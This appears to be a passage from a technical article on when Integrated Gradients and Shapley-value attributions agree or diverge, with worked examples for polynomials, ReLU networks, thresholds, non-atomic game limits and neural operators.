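The argument covers any smooth function that stays the same when the features in u swap their levels, whether or not it is a product. This is why the two methods agree on the cube of a sum at (1, 1). The larger of x₁ and x₂ is also symmetric, but it is not smooth. Its kink lies along the diagonal, so IG is undefined for it at (1, 1).

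The condition applies in unit-cube coordinates, not in the model's own units, and this is a severe restriction. Take exp(x₁)exp(x₂) with a baseline of zeros. At (1, 1), the rescaled function is exp(z₁)exp(z₂), and both methods give each feature half of e² − 1, or about 3.2. At (5, 1), it is exp(5z₁)exp(z₂). The two factors are no longer the same function, and the agreement is gone:

| exp(x₁)exp(x₂) at (5, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
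|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 335.4 | 67.1 | 402.4 |
| Shapley value | 274.1 | 128.4 | 402.4 |

Agreement here depends on the model, the baseline and the explained input together, whereas for multilinear functions it depends on the model alone. A bank that found the two methods matched for one loan applicant could not conclude that they would match for the next. Hama and colleagues call the interactions in their result "still quite special", because each interaction must stay the same when the features are swapped.

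### An exact test for polynomials

Examining one term at a time settles the question completely for polynomials. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes how each method divides the value of a monomial, a product of powers such as z₁²z₂, among its variables.

On the diagonal, the slope of z₁²z₂ is 2t² for the first feature and t² for the second. These average 2/3 and 1/3, so IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value uses only the corners, where every variable is 0 or 1, so z₁²z₂ equals z₁z₂ and each feature gets half. In general, the Shapley value divides a monomial equally among the variables present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros, where IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2.

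To test a polynomial, rewrite it in unit-cube coordinates and multiply it out. For each term, let c be the coefficient, aᵢ the exponent of zᵢ, d the sum of all the exponents and k the number of different variables. Then

IGᵢ − φᵢ = Σ c × ( aᵢ/d − 1/k )

where the sum runs over the terms that contain zᵢ. The two methods agree exactly when this is zero for every feature.

The running example multiplies out to (5z₁ + z₂)³ = 125z₁³ + 75z₁²z₂ + 15z₁z₂² + z₂³.

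| Term | Size | IG's credit to x₁ | Shapley credit to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125z₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 75z₁²z₂ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 15z₁z₂² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| z₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

The second term puts IG 12.5 above the Shapley value and the third puts it 2.5 below, so the gap is 10. For a general explained input (p, q), the same calculation gives a gap of pq(p − q)/2, which is zero if p and q are equal or if one of the features does not change.

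Only terms with unequal exponents can cause a disagreement. A term such as z₁²z₂² causes none, even though it is not multilinear. From a baseline of zeros, the two methods therefore agree on x₁²x₂² at every explained input, because rescaling changes only the coefficient. This is consistent with Sun and Sundararajan's theorem, which requires agreement from every baseline. From the baseline (1, 1), multiplying out also produces terms in z₁²z₂ and z₁z₂². If both features change, the disagreements from these two terms cancel only when the features change by the same amount.

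Differences between the two methods can also cancel across terms without any symmetry. On 3x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂³ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both methods give each feature 2.5. Compared with the Shapley value, IG gives x₁ 0.5 more on the first term and 0.5 less on the second. Matching attributions at one input are therefore weak evidence that a model has the right form.

The test extends to functions with a Taylor series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use such series to extend their monomial rule to networks with smooth activation functions. The series around the baseline does not always converge, though they assume it does for every smooth function of the kind they consider. For example, the series around 0 for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), diverges when |s| > π. The term-by-term test is safe only if the series converges over the whole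 cube.

### Which parts of a neural network qualify

Much of a network consists of weighted sums, including fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A stack of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a network made only of these parts would be only a linear model, and the two methods would agree on it.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an attention score measures how relevant one word is to another. In the basic design, the score is the dot product of two vectors, each a linear function of the layer's input. Multiplied out, it contains only squares and two-feature products, so IG and the Shapley value agree exactly on how the layer's inputs contribute to it. The agreement usually ends at the next step, where the layer turns the scores into weights and multiplies them by a third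 linear function of the input. Multiplying two functions on which the methods agree can produce one on which they disagree if the functions share features. Even if the layer used the raw scores as weights, the result could contain terms such as x₁²x₂, on which the methods disagree.

Activation functions are a more basic obstacle. A typical unit computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ is the activation function, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Differentiating twice with respect to xᵢ and once with respect to xⱼ gives wᵢ²wⱼσ‴. If a unit uses at least two features, this is zero everywhere only if σ‴ is zero everywhere, which means σ is at most quadratic. The sigmoid and the other smooth activation functions in common use don't meet this condition.

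ReLU units have no third derivative at their kinks, so the test doesn't apply to them directly. If no unit in a ReLU network switches on or off anywhere in the cube, the network is linear there and the methods agree. But this must hold at every corner as well as along the diagonal, which is hard to imagine for a photograph and a black baseline. Smoothing the kinks would not help. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve and proves that IG's attributions approach those for the original network as the curves get sharper, provided the line does not run along a kink. The Shapley values also approach the original ones, because the outputs at the corners do, so any gap in the ReLU network reappears in its smooth copies.

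Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides exponentials by their sum. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the layer's current values. Neither operation is multilinear, and even a ratio of two multilinear functions generally isn't multilinear. Batch normalization is an exception, because after training it usually scales and shifts by fixed constants, which is linear.

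The choice of output can therefore decide whether the methods agree. In a logistic regression with log-odds 5x₁ + x₂ − 3, again going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both methods credit x₁ with 5 and x₂ with 1 when the output is the log-odds. The predicted probability, which is the sigmoid of the log-odds, rises by 0.905. IG credits 0.754 of this to x₁ and 0.151 to x₂, while the Shapley value credits 0.833 to x₁ and 0.072 to x₂, so x₂ gets about twice as much from IG. For a deep classifier, explaining the score before the final softmax removes this source of disagreement, but not those in the earlier layers.

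The two methods can also differ on a trained network even when they agree exactly on the function that generated its training data. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy observations from a sum of five one-variable functions, on which the two methods agree exactly, and trained a ReLU network on them. They then compared the two methods' attributions for the network at 100 randomly chosen inputs. The attributions no longer agreed exactly, although Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial.

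## Functions on which the two disagree, and by how much

Feng and colleagues found only small differences between the two methods on their trained network, but the methods' definitions allow differences of any size. The Shapley value uses only the model's values at the corners of the unit cube, while Integrated Gradients (IG) uses only its slopes along the main diagonal, so one can alter a model to change one method's attributions by any amount without changing the other's.

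### Changing one result without the other

Both methods give each feature 1/2 for the function z₁z₂. Adding the term 6z₁(1 − z₁)z₂ doesn't change the Shapley values, because the term is zero whenever z₁ is 0 or 1, which includes all four corners. But it does change the Integrated Gradients values, which are the average slopes along the diagonal z₁ = z₂ = t. The slope in z₁ is now 7t − 12t², which averages −1/2, and the slope in z₂ is 7t − 6t², which averages 3/2.

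Add 3z₁(z₁ − z₂)² to z₁z₂ instead. Both partial derivatives of this term are zero wherever z₁ = z₂, so IG doesn't change. But the output at the corner (1, 0) rises from 0 to 3. Feature x₁ adds 3 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, an average of 2. Feature x₂ adds nothing if it goes first and subtracts 2 if it goes second, an average of −1.

| Function | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
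|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| z₁z₂ + 6z₁(1 − z₁)z₂ | −1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| z₁z₂ + 3z₁(z₁ − z₂)² | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 and −1 |

If we add both terms, with coefficients a and b in place of 6 and 3, IG gives x₁ an attribution of 1/2 − a/6 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2 + b/2. We can choose a and b to make these any two numbers, even though the total change in output is always 1. The gap therefore has no general bound, either in absolute terms or as a fraction of the total. The two methods can also disagree on signs and rankings. With a = 6 and b = 3, IG gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of −1/2 and 3/2, while the Shapley value gives them 2 and −1.

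### A bound for models with limited curvature

To get a bound, one has to limit how fast the interaction between features changes from place to place. With two features, the gap is half the difference between the interaction below the diagonal and the interaction above it. Each point (a, b) below the diagonal has a mirror image (b, a) above it, and if the interaction is equal at the two points, they cancel. Let K₁ be the largest size of ∂³g/∂z₁²∂z₂ anywhere in the square, and K₂ the largest size of ∂³g/∂z₁∂z₂². The interaction at the two mirror points then differs by at most (K₁ + K₂)(a − b), and adding this up over the triangle gives

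|IG₁ − φ₁| ≤ (K₁ + K₂)/12

These same third derivatives must be zero for the methods to agree at every input. The two altered functions in the table reach the bound, with gaps of 1 and 1.5. For the running example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), K₁ is 150 and K₂ is 30, so the bound is 15, and the gap is 10.

The distance between the baseline and the explained input matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues work out both attributions for x₁x₂² with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting one of their formulas from the other leaves a simple expression,

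φ₁ − IG₁ = Δ₁Δ₂²/6

where Δᵢ is the amount by which feature i changes. For this function the gap doesn't depend on where the baseline is, only on how far the features move from it. If both changes are halved, the gap falls to an eighth.

The same is roughly true of any smooth model, because a third derivative in unit-cube coordinates contains three factors of distance. The total change in output usually shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so the relative gap shrinks too. In the running example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (4.5, 0.9) shortens the line to a tenth of its length. The gap falls from 10 to 0.01, while the total change falls only from 216 to 58.5. IG is therefore a much safer substitute when the baseline is a similar input, such as last month's data for the same customer, than when it is a black image or a row of zeros. But the baseline also determines what the attributions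 explain, so one can't choose a nearby baseline just to make the methods agree.

Nobody is likely to know K₁ and K₂ for a deep network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which derives stability bounds for attributions, uses limits on a network's slopes and on how fast they change only for theoretical analysis, because the exact values are intractable to compute. Smoothing the kinks of a ReLU network supplies the missing third derivatives, but the paper's limit on how fast the slopes can change is inversely proportional to the width of the smoothing, so such a limit becomes less useful as the smoothed network gets closer to the real one.

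### Minimum and maximum

Kinks can cause large gaps between the two methods even in simple functions. Take min(x₁, x₂) at the explained input (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros. At each point on IG's line the features are 5t and t, so x₂ is the smaller. The slope is 0 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, so IG gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For the Shapley value, switching on the first feature leaves the minimum at 0, and switching on the second adds 1. Each feature goes second in one of the two orderings, so each gets 0.5.

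Both results make sense. IG gives x₁ no credit because a slightly larger x₁ would not change the output. The Shapley value does credit x₁ because the minimum would have stayed at zero without it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same example with the input (1, 3) and get the same split, with IG giving all the credit to the smaller feature.

The February 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi has other numbers for this example. It uses the input (5, 1) and gives the Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5. These values don't follow from the paper's own definition, which sets absent features to their baseline value of 0. They come from leaving absent features out of the minimum, so that x₁ alone gives 5 and x₂ alone gives 1. Then x₁ adds 5 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second, while x₂ adds 1 if it goes first and −4 if it goes second. Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the result as x₁ pushing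 the minimum up and x₂ pushing it down. Under the stated definition, a negative value is impossible because raising a feature from 0 never lowers the minimum.

IG can also change abruptly when the input barely changes. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the minimum rises only slightly, but IG's attribution to x₁ falls from 0.99 to 0 because x₁ is no longer the smaller feature. Its Shapley value rises from 0.495 to 0.5. The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, a property listed by Sundararajan and Najmi, but IG does not. This property requires that increasing a feature never reduces its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature increases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common class of functions for which IG can be hypersensitive in this way.

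When x₁ = x₂, the whole line lies on the kink, where neither the minimum nor the maximum has a gradient. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points this out for the maximum. The original IG paper required only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere. Both functions meet that condition, but it isn't enough to make the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. For that, the gradient has to exist at almost every point of the line that IG follows.

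For max(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives 5 and 0, and the Shapley value gives 4.5 and 0.5. Whenever both features are positive, the Shapley value gives the smaller one half its value and IG gives it nothing. If the features have opposite signs, the two methods agree. Feng and colleagues are especially interested in the maximum because it arises naturally in ReLU networks, which can compute it exactly as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). They plot both methods' attributions for inputs between −1 and 1 and find that they can differ quite a lot. Their printed formula for IG attributes the output to x₁ when x₁ + x₂ > 0, but with a zero baseline the condition should be x₁ > x₂.

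Image networks often contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Suppose a patch contains the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the baseline is all zeros. IG credits the whole output of 4 to the largest value. The Shapley value splits the first unit of output equally among all four values, the second among the three largest, and the third among the two largest, then gives the fourth to the largest, so the attributions are about 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Both methods rank the largest value first, but IG leaves the other three tied at zero.

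### Thresholds and saturation

For a single unit with activation function H, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a closed form for IG in which each feature's attribution is proportional to its weight times its change. The shape of H affects the total attribution but not the proportions. The proportions under the Shapley value do depend on the shape, because the Shapley value uses the unit's output when only some of the features are on.

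Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree on a ReLU unit with a threshold. The table gives their attributions for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b) at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros.

| Threshold b | Output | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.17 and 0.83 | 4.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

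For any threshold b between 1 and 5, the Shapley value gives x₂ exactly 0.5, because x₂ does nothing alone and adds 1 once x₁ is on. IG's attribution to x₂ falls steadily as b rises, from above the Shapley value at b = 1 to equal to it at b = 3 and a third of it at b = 5. Whether IG gives x₂ more or less than the Shapley value therefore depends on the threshold, which differs from unit to unit in a trained network.

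Saturation, where the output stops rising once the sum is large enough, has a similar effect. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (5, 1), either feature alone brings the output to its ceiling of 1, so the Shapley value gives each 0.5. IG divides the credit 5 to 1 because the output reaches its ceiling at t = 1/6 on the line, and by then x₁ has contributed five times as much to the sum as x₂.

In a single unit whose activation function never decreases, the two methods put the features in the same order. If feature i's weight times its change in input is larger than feature j's, adding i to any coalition gives at least as high an output as adding j, so i's Shapley value is at least as high. IG gives the same order because its attributions are proportional to those products.

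IG and the Shapley value can disagree with just two units. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and consider ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(−s) at (5, −1), again with a baseline of zeros. Along the diagonal s is positive, so the second unit stays off and IG gives 5 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. But when only x₂ changes from 0 to −1, s is −1 and the second unit outputs 2. So x₂ adds 2 if it goes first and −1 if it goes second, and its Shapley value is 0.5. As a result, x₂ appears to lower the output under IG but raise it under the Shapley value.

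Lundstrom and colleagues show that such conflicts of sign can't happen if the model never decreases as the features move from baseline to explained input. Attributions are then never negative along any route that moves each feature in only one direction, which includes IG's line and the edge routes that the Shapley value averages over. Every attribution therefore lies between zero and the total change in output, so the two methods can't differ on any feature by more than that total.

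The gap can be as large as this limit allows. For example, suppose a lender's model has two features, credit history and income, both in unit-cube coordinates. The model outputs 1 (approval) if history is at least 0.9, or if history is at least 0.1 and income is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. IG needs gradients, so we replace each jump with a very steep but smooth rise. A full credit history is enough for approval, and income without any history has no effect, so the Shapley value attributes the whole output to history. On IG's line, the output rises at t = 0.5, when income reaches its threshold, so IG attributes the whole output to income.

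Disagreements over rank and sign also occur in real data. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides each feature's change into small steps and calculates Shapley values for the steps. Its results approach IG's as the steps get smaller. On a German credit data set, accounting for the route between the corners changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. On a heart disease data set, the ordinary Shapley value gave cholesterol a positive contribution in a case where Aumann-SHAP gave it a negative one. These results are only indirect evidence about IG, because Aumann-SHAP equals IG only in the limit. Both signs are correct under their own definitions, though Belahcen and Mussard call the positive one an error. As Sarpong and Commey point out, attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong.

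### Nonlinear changes of units

A nonlinear change in a feature's units can change IG's attributions, but not the Shapley values, even when every prediction stays the same. In the running example, storing x₁ as its square root changed IG's attributions, and storing it as other powers can change them much more.

| Stored version of x₁ | IG's credit to x₁ | IG's credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| tenth root | 208.9 | 7.1 |
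| square root | 192.5 | 23.5 |
| x₁ itself | 180 | 36 |
| power 1.618 | 170 | 46 |
| square | 165.5 | 50.5 |
| tenth power | 138.2 | 77.8 |

Depending on the power chosen, x₁ can get any credit between 125 and 215, the amounts it gets from the two edge routes. IG happens to match the Shapley value at a power of about 1.618. With two features and a smooth model, some change of units always produces a match, because the credit varies continuously between the two edge results and the Shapley value is their average. But finding that change of units requires knowing the Shapley value.

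Some nonlinear changes to the features leave IG unchanged. If an analyst raises every feature to the same power and the baseline is zero, the new path follows the same straight line at an uneven speed, so IG stays the same. IG can change when the analyst transforms features in different ways, such as by taking the logarithm of income but leaving age in years.

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that a version of the Shapley value based on the data distribution is also unaffected by such changes of units. It adds that they can still affect model training. A network trained on the logarithm of income is usually a different function from one trained on income itself, so its Shapley values can differ as well. The Shapley value's advantage is only that it adds no dependence on units beyond the one that comes from training.

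### Models without usable slopes

IG fails more completely on models whose output changes in steps. For example, a small decision tree might output 1 if x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to (5, 1) raises the output by 1, and the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. The tree's slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined, so IG gives both features 0 and accounts for none of the increase.

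Unlike the other disagreements, the one on trees with jumps shows up in the usual check that the attributions add up to the change in output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that they do, and a tree with a jump meets neither. The first is that the model is continuously differentiable everywhere. The second is that it is Lipschitz continuous and is differentiable at almost every point of each line between a baseline and an input.

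Replacing the jumps with steep, smooth rises makes IG complete again, but IG still doesn't match the Shapley value. On the line, x₁ passes its threshold at t = 0.6 and x₂ at t = 0.8. The output rises only at t = 0.8, so the share of credit IG gives x₂ approaches 100% as the rises get steeper.

The smooth version is also hard to compute. Suppose the output rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a thousandth of the line. With 50 steps, there is about a 5% chance that one of the points lands on the rise. That point then contributes a slope of 1,000 divided by 50, so the attributions add up to 20; otherwise they add up to 0. A differentiable network with very steep regions can cause the same problem. Ward and colleagues avoid it for trees by modifying IG to treat jumps separately.

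Categorical features cause a related difficulty, because there may be no meaningful input halfway between "has a checking account" and "has none". Belahcen and Mussard handle this by averaging the model's outputs for the two categories, with weights that shift gradually from one to the other, which makes the model linear in that feature. Treating every feature this way produces the multilinear extension, and IG on it gives exactly the Shapley value. However, this may not save computation, because each point on the line then requires an average over all the coalitions.

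## Whether many features bring the two together

Integrated Gradients (IG) and the Shapley value differ because the Shapley value switches each feature on in one large step. For smooth models, splitting each feature's step into many small ones shrinks the gap. Whether having many features that each matter little also shrinks it depends on how the model combines them.

### Cutting features into small steps

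Sundararajan and Najmi describe the classic link between the two methods. The change in each feature is divided into m equal steps, and the Shapley value is computed with every step as a player. A feature's attribution is the sum over its own steps. With m = 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, the result approaches IG if the model is smooth.

In the running example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, setting m = 2 gives x₁ two steps of 2.5 and x₂ two steps of 0.5. The steps of one feature are interchangeable, so the 24 orderings reduce to six equally likely routes.

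| Order of the steps | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂ | 125 | 91 |
| x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂ | 155 | 61 |
| x₁, x₂, x₂, x₁ | 188.75 | 27.25 |
| x₂, x₁, x₁, x₂ | 166.25 | 49.75 |
| x₂, x₁, x₂, x₁ | 200 | 16 |
| x₂, x₂, x₁, x₁ | 215 | 1 |
| Average | 175 | 41 |

The top and bottom routes are the same edge routes as before. The other four pass through the inside of the square, and including them moves the average halfway from the Shapley value (170 and 46) to IG (180 and 36).

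For general m, we can use the random arrival times from Owen's formula. Suppose that a step of size w arrives at time t, and let Y be the total size of the steps already there. The output rises by

(Y + w)³ − Y³ = 3wY² + 3w²Y + w³

Write S for the sum of all the step sizes and Q for the sum of their squares. Each of the other steps is present with probability t, independently, so Y has mean t(S − w) and variance t(1 − t)(Q − w²). The average of Y² is the square of the mean plus the variance. Averaging over t as well gives the step's Shapley value:

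φ = wS² + ½w(Q − Sw)

However finely we cut the features, S is 6. The terms wS² therefore add up to 5 × 36 = 180 for x₁ and 1 × 36 = 36 for x₂, which are the IG attributions. The rest is the gap. There are m steps of size 5/m and m steps of size 1/m, so Q = 26/m. For one step of x₁, the second term is ½ × 5/m × (26/m − 30/m) = −10/m², and there are m such steps. The attributions are therefore

x₁: 180 − 10/m  x₂: 36 + 10/m

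With ten steps per feature they are 179 and 37, and with a hundred they are 179.9 and 36.1.

This happens because most routes stay close to the diagonal when m is large. At time t, the fraction of x₁'s steps taken averages t, with a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/m). At t = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for m = 1 and 0.05 for m = 100. With large m, each step is also so short that the change in output is almost exactly the slope times the step.

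This limit explains what IG computes, but it doesn't show how close IG is to the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ themselves, which are still 170 and 46. Cutting x₁ into steps introduces inputs where x₁ is partly on, which the ordinary Shapley value never uses.

### Games with a continuum of players

The theory behind this limit comes from economics. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom has special significance. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) describes such games as models of competition among many participants with no appreciable individual influence. One example is an economy of producers who pool their raw materials and redistribute them. Aumann and Shapley set out the full theory in a 1974 book, and IG is their formula applied to a machine-learning model.

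*Values and Derivatives* explains that the formula averages a player's marginal contribution over "perfect samples" of every size. If a random tenth of a very large population of producers arrives first, that group will own almost exactly a tenth of the raw materials and a tenth of the machines. The group is a scaled-down copy of the whole population, so in unit-cube coordinates it is a point on the diagonal.

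One consequence, which Neyman calls the diagonal property, is that two games have the same value if they agree on every coalition that is almost a perfect sample, even if they differ on all the others. With a continuum of players, ignoring the other coalitions doesn't change the value, because a random coalition is practically certain to be almost a perfect sample.

The limit also needs some smoothness. Neyman lists the minimum of three quantities as a game for which it fails. For min(x₁, x₂, x₃) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets a third if we cut all three equally finely. If we instead cut x₁ much more finely than the other two, then at time t, x₁ is almost exactly t, while x₂ and x₃ fluctuate around t. Feature x₁ is the smallest only when both of the others are above t, which has probability 1/4, so its credit tends to 1/4 and the others get 3/8 each. The result depends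 on how we cut the features, so there is no single limit for IG to equal. IG is also undefined here, as it is for the minimum of two equal features.

### Many features, each left whole

People rarely want to divide a pixel or a person's income into steps. The practical question is therefore whether the ordinary Shapley value approaches IG when a model has hundreds of features, each either fully on or fully off.

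The formula for the cube helps here too, because it holds for any set of players. Suppose that the model in unit-cube coordinates is (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)³, with one weight per feature. Then IGᵢ = wᵢS², and

φᵢ − IGᵢ = ½wᵢ(Q − Swᵢ)

where S is now the sum of the weights and Q the sum of their squares. Let pᵢ = wᵢ/S be feature i's share of the total weight. As a fraction of IG's own attribution, the gap is ½(Σpⱼ² − pᵢ), where the sum runs over all the features. If no weight is negative, both terms in the bracket lie between zero and the largest share, so the relative gap is at most half the largest share. For example, if no feature has more than 2% of the total weight, every Shapley value is within 1% of the IG attribution.

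Neyman states a much more general result. Suppose the model is a fixed smooth function of a fixed number of weighted sums, with no negative weights. As the largest weight shrinks, each feature's Shapley value approaches the integral along the diagonal, which is IG. The error becomes small even relative to that feature's own weight, so the two methods agree on individual features and not just on the total.

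The proof relies on the weighted sum staying close to its mean when there are many features. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum over a random coalition at level t has mean t and variance t(1 − t) × Σwⱼ². With n equal weights, the standard deviation at t = 0.5 is 0.5/√n, which is 0.16 for ten features and 0.018 for the 784 pixels of a small image. A smooth function is nearly linear over such a narrow range, so its average over the coalitions is close to its output at the average input, where IG computes its gradients.

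Similar agreement can hold even when the function jumps. In a weighted vote, a proposal passes when its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. Neyman proved that the Shapley values come close to the voting weights if the largest weight is small compared with the quota's distance from both zero and the total. IG also gives the voting weights if we replace the jump with a steep, smooth rise.

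The result for smooth functions assumes a fixed function. A network trained on larger images is a different function from one trained on small images, and it may bend more sharply. If a unit goes from off to on while its weighted sum rises by 0.01, a spread of 0.018 is wider than the whole transition.

### A few features that dominate

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) doubt that the theory fits ordinary models well. It assumes that each player (here, each feature) is negligible, but real models may have a limited number of features, some of which matter a lot.

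Adding small features does not bring the Shapley value and IG together if a large feature remains. In the cube example, if one feature has half the total weight and the other half is spread evenly over a huge number of small ones, the sum of the squared shares is about 1/4. The large feature's Shapley value is 12.5% below its IG attribution, and each small feature's is 12.5% above. These percentages hardly change between a thousand small features and a million.

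With a threshold, the gap can be much larger. For example, one shareholder in a company might have 40% of the votes, while a vast number of small shareholders have the other 60%. A proposal needs half the votes. The large shareholder decides the outcome if the small ones who arrived earlier hold between 10% and 50% of all votes. This happens when t, the fraction of small shareholders who arrived earlier, is between 1/6 and 5/6, so the large shareholder's Shapley value is 2/3. IG on a steep, smooth version of the vote gives 0.4, the shareholder's share of the votes.

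Game theorists call the small players in such a game an "ocean". *Values of Large Games, I* proves that when a block of votes is split into smaller and smaller pieces, the values of the other players converge to a limit. The example shows that this limit can differ from the values IG gives. IG and the Shapley value could also differ in a credit model with 300 fields if one field, such as a past default, has much of the weight.

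### Models that read contrasts

So far the weights have all been positive. Networks also use negative weights, which let a unit compare features instead of adding them up. With negative weights, having more features can widen the gap between the two methods.

One example is the cube of a weighted sum of 100 features in unit-cube coordinates, where 51 features have weight 1 and 49 have weight −1. The weights add up to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 8. IG gives each positive feature 4 and each negative feature −4. By the formula above, with S = 2 and Q = 100, the Shapley values are 53 and −55. Both sets of attributions add up to 8. On the diagonal, the sum never exceeds 2, but in a random coalition at t = 0.5 it has a standard deviation of 5, and cubing amplifies the large deviations. Adding more pairs of features with weights 1 and −1 leaves IG's attributions unchanged, while the Shapley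 values keep growing in magnitude.

Neyman's result does not apply here because it excludes negative weights. He notes that, for thresholds, a weighted vote among a continuum of players has a limit of this kind only if no weight is negative.

Image models have reason to compare neighboring pixels, because that is how one finds edges. The simplest such comparison is the squared difference (z₁ − z₂)². It is always zero on the diagonal. In a random coalition, it is 1 when exactly one of the two pixels is on, so its average is 2t(1 − t), which peaks at 1/2 when t = 1/2. If we average the squared difference over many pairs of neighbors in a random coalition, the result concentrates as the image grows, but on 2t(1 − t) rather than the diagonal's value of zero.

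With a real photograph, the contrast on IG's line can be tiny, though not exactly zero. Suppose two neighboring pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.7, and the baseline is black. At half brightness, their squared difference is 0.0025. If each pixel is instead independently kept or set to black with equal probability, the squared difference averages 0.285, more than a hundred times as much.

IG and the Shapley value give the same attributions for a squared difference alone, because it contains only one-variable terms and a product of two features. They differ when the squared difference is multiplied by another feature or passed through a further nonlinear step. Let C be the average squared difference over all pairs of neighboring pixels, and let the model be z₀C for another feature z₀. IG gives z₀ nothing, because C is zero along the diagonal. The Shapley value gives z₀ the average of 2t(1 −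 t) over t from 0 to 1, which is 1/3, and the pixels share −1/3. This gap does not depend on the number of pixels.

The example also shows that random coalitions do not come closer to the diagonal in input space as the number of features grows. At t = 0.5, every corner of the cube is √n/2 from the center, which is half the length of the diagonal in any number of dimensions. Only averages over many features concentrate, so the concentration argument works only for a model that responds to such averages.

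Convolutional networks don't fit this condition well. A unit in the first layer often takes input from a patch only a few pixels wide. A larger image adds more units, but each pixel still has the same influence within its patch. By the time later layers average over large areas, the first layer has already responded to the static. Hama and colleagues prove the agreement in high dimensions for a function they build from a data set, not for an arbitrary network.

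Ancona and colleagues account for the spread when they estimate Shapley values. For each coalition size, they treat the input to the first layer as random and pass its mean and variance through the network. If they set the variance to zero, they would just be evaluating the network at the average input.

### Inputs that are continuous functions

Small players arise naturally in some models. A neural operator is a network that takes a whole function as its input, such as the temperature along a rod, and predicts another, such as the temperature a minute later. The same network can take the profile sampled at 128 points or at 1,024. Because the points are samples of one continuous profile, we can ask what happens as they get closer together.

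*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) applies the Aumann-Shapley theory to models whose input is a function. It covers the function's domain with overlapping smooth masks that add up to 1 everywhere. A coalition is a region of the domain, and it turns up each mask by the fraction of the mask's weight inside that region. The paper proves that if the network is smooth, this game has a unique Aumann-Shapley value, given by the IG formula for functions. The Shapley values on finer and finer divisions of the domain converge to this value.

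The proof's concentration argument needs averaging, which the masks build into the definition of the game. If a coalition contains every other point under a mask, the mask goes to half strength, and the network receives a smooth input instead of static. In their experiments, however, Stiller and colleagues use a separate set of masks for each grid, in effect switching each point fully on or off, and they acknowledge that the convergence result does not strictly cover this. Agreement then depends on the network doing the averaging. That is plausible for heat flow, because heat spreads and fine static in the starting temperature soon evens out.

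They compared 50-step IG with a reference estimate of the Shapley values on several physical problems. The results below are medians for Burgers' equation, a simple model of steepening waves, and for the shallow water equations. The error is relative to the size of the reference values, so attributions of zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

| Problem | Grid points | Correlation with Shapley values | Error |
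|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.999 | 0.043 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.997 | 0.094 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.317 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.915 | 0.455 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.529 |

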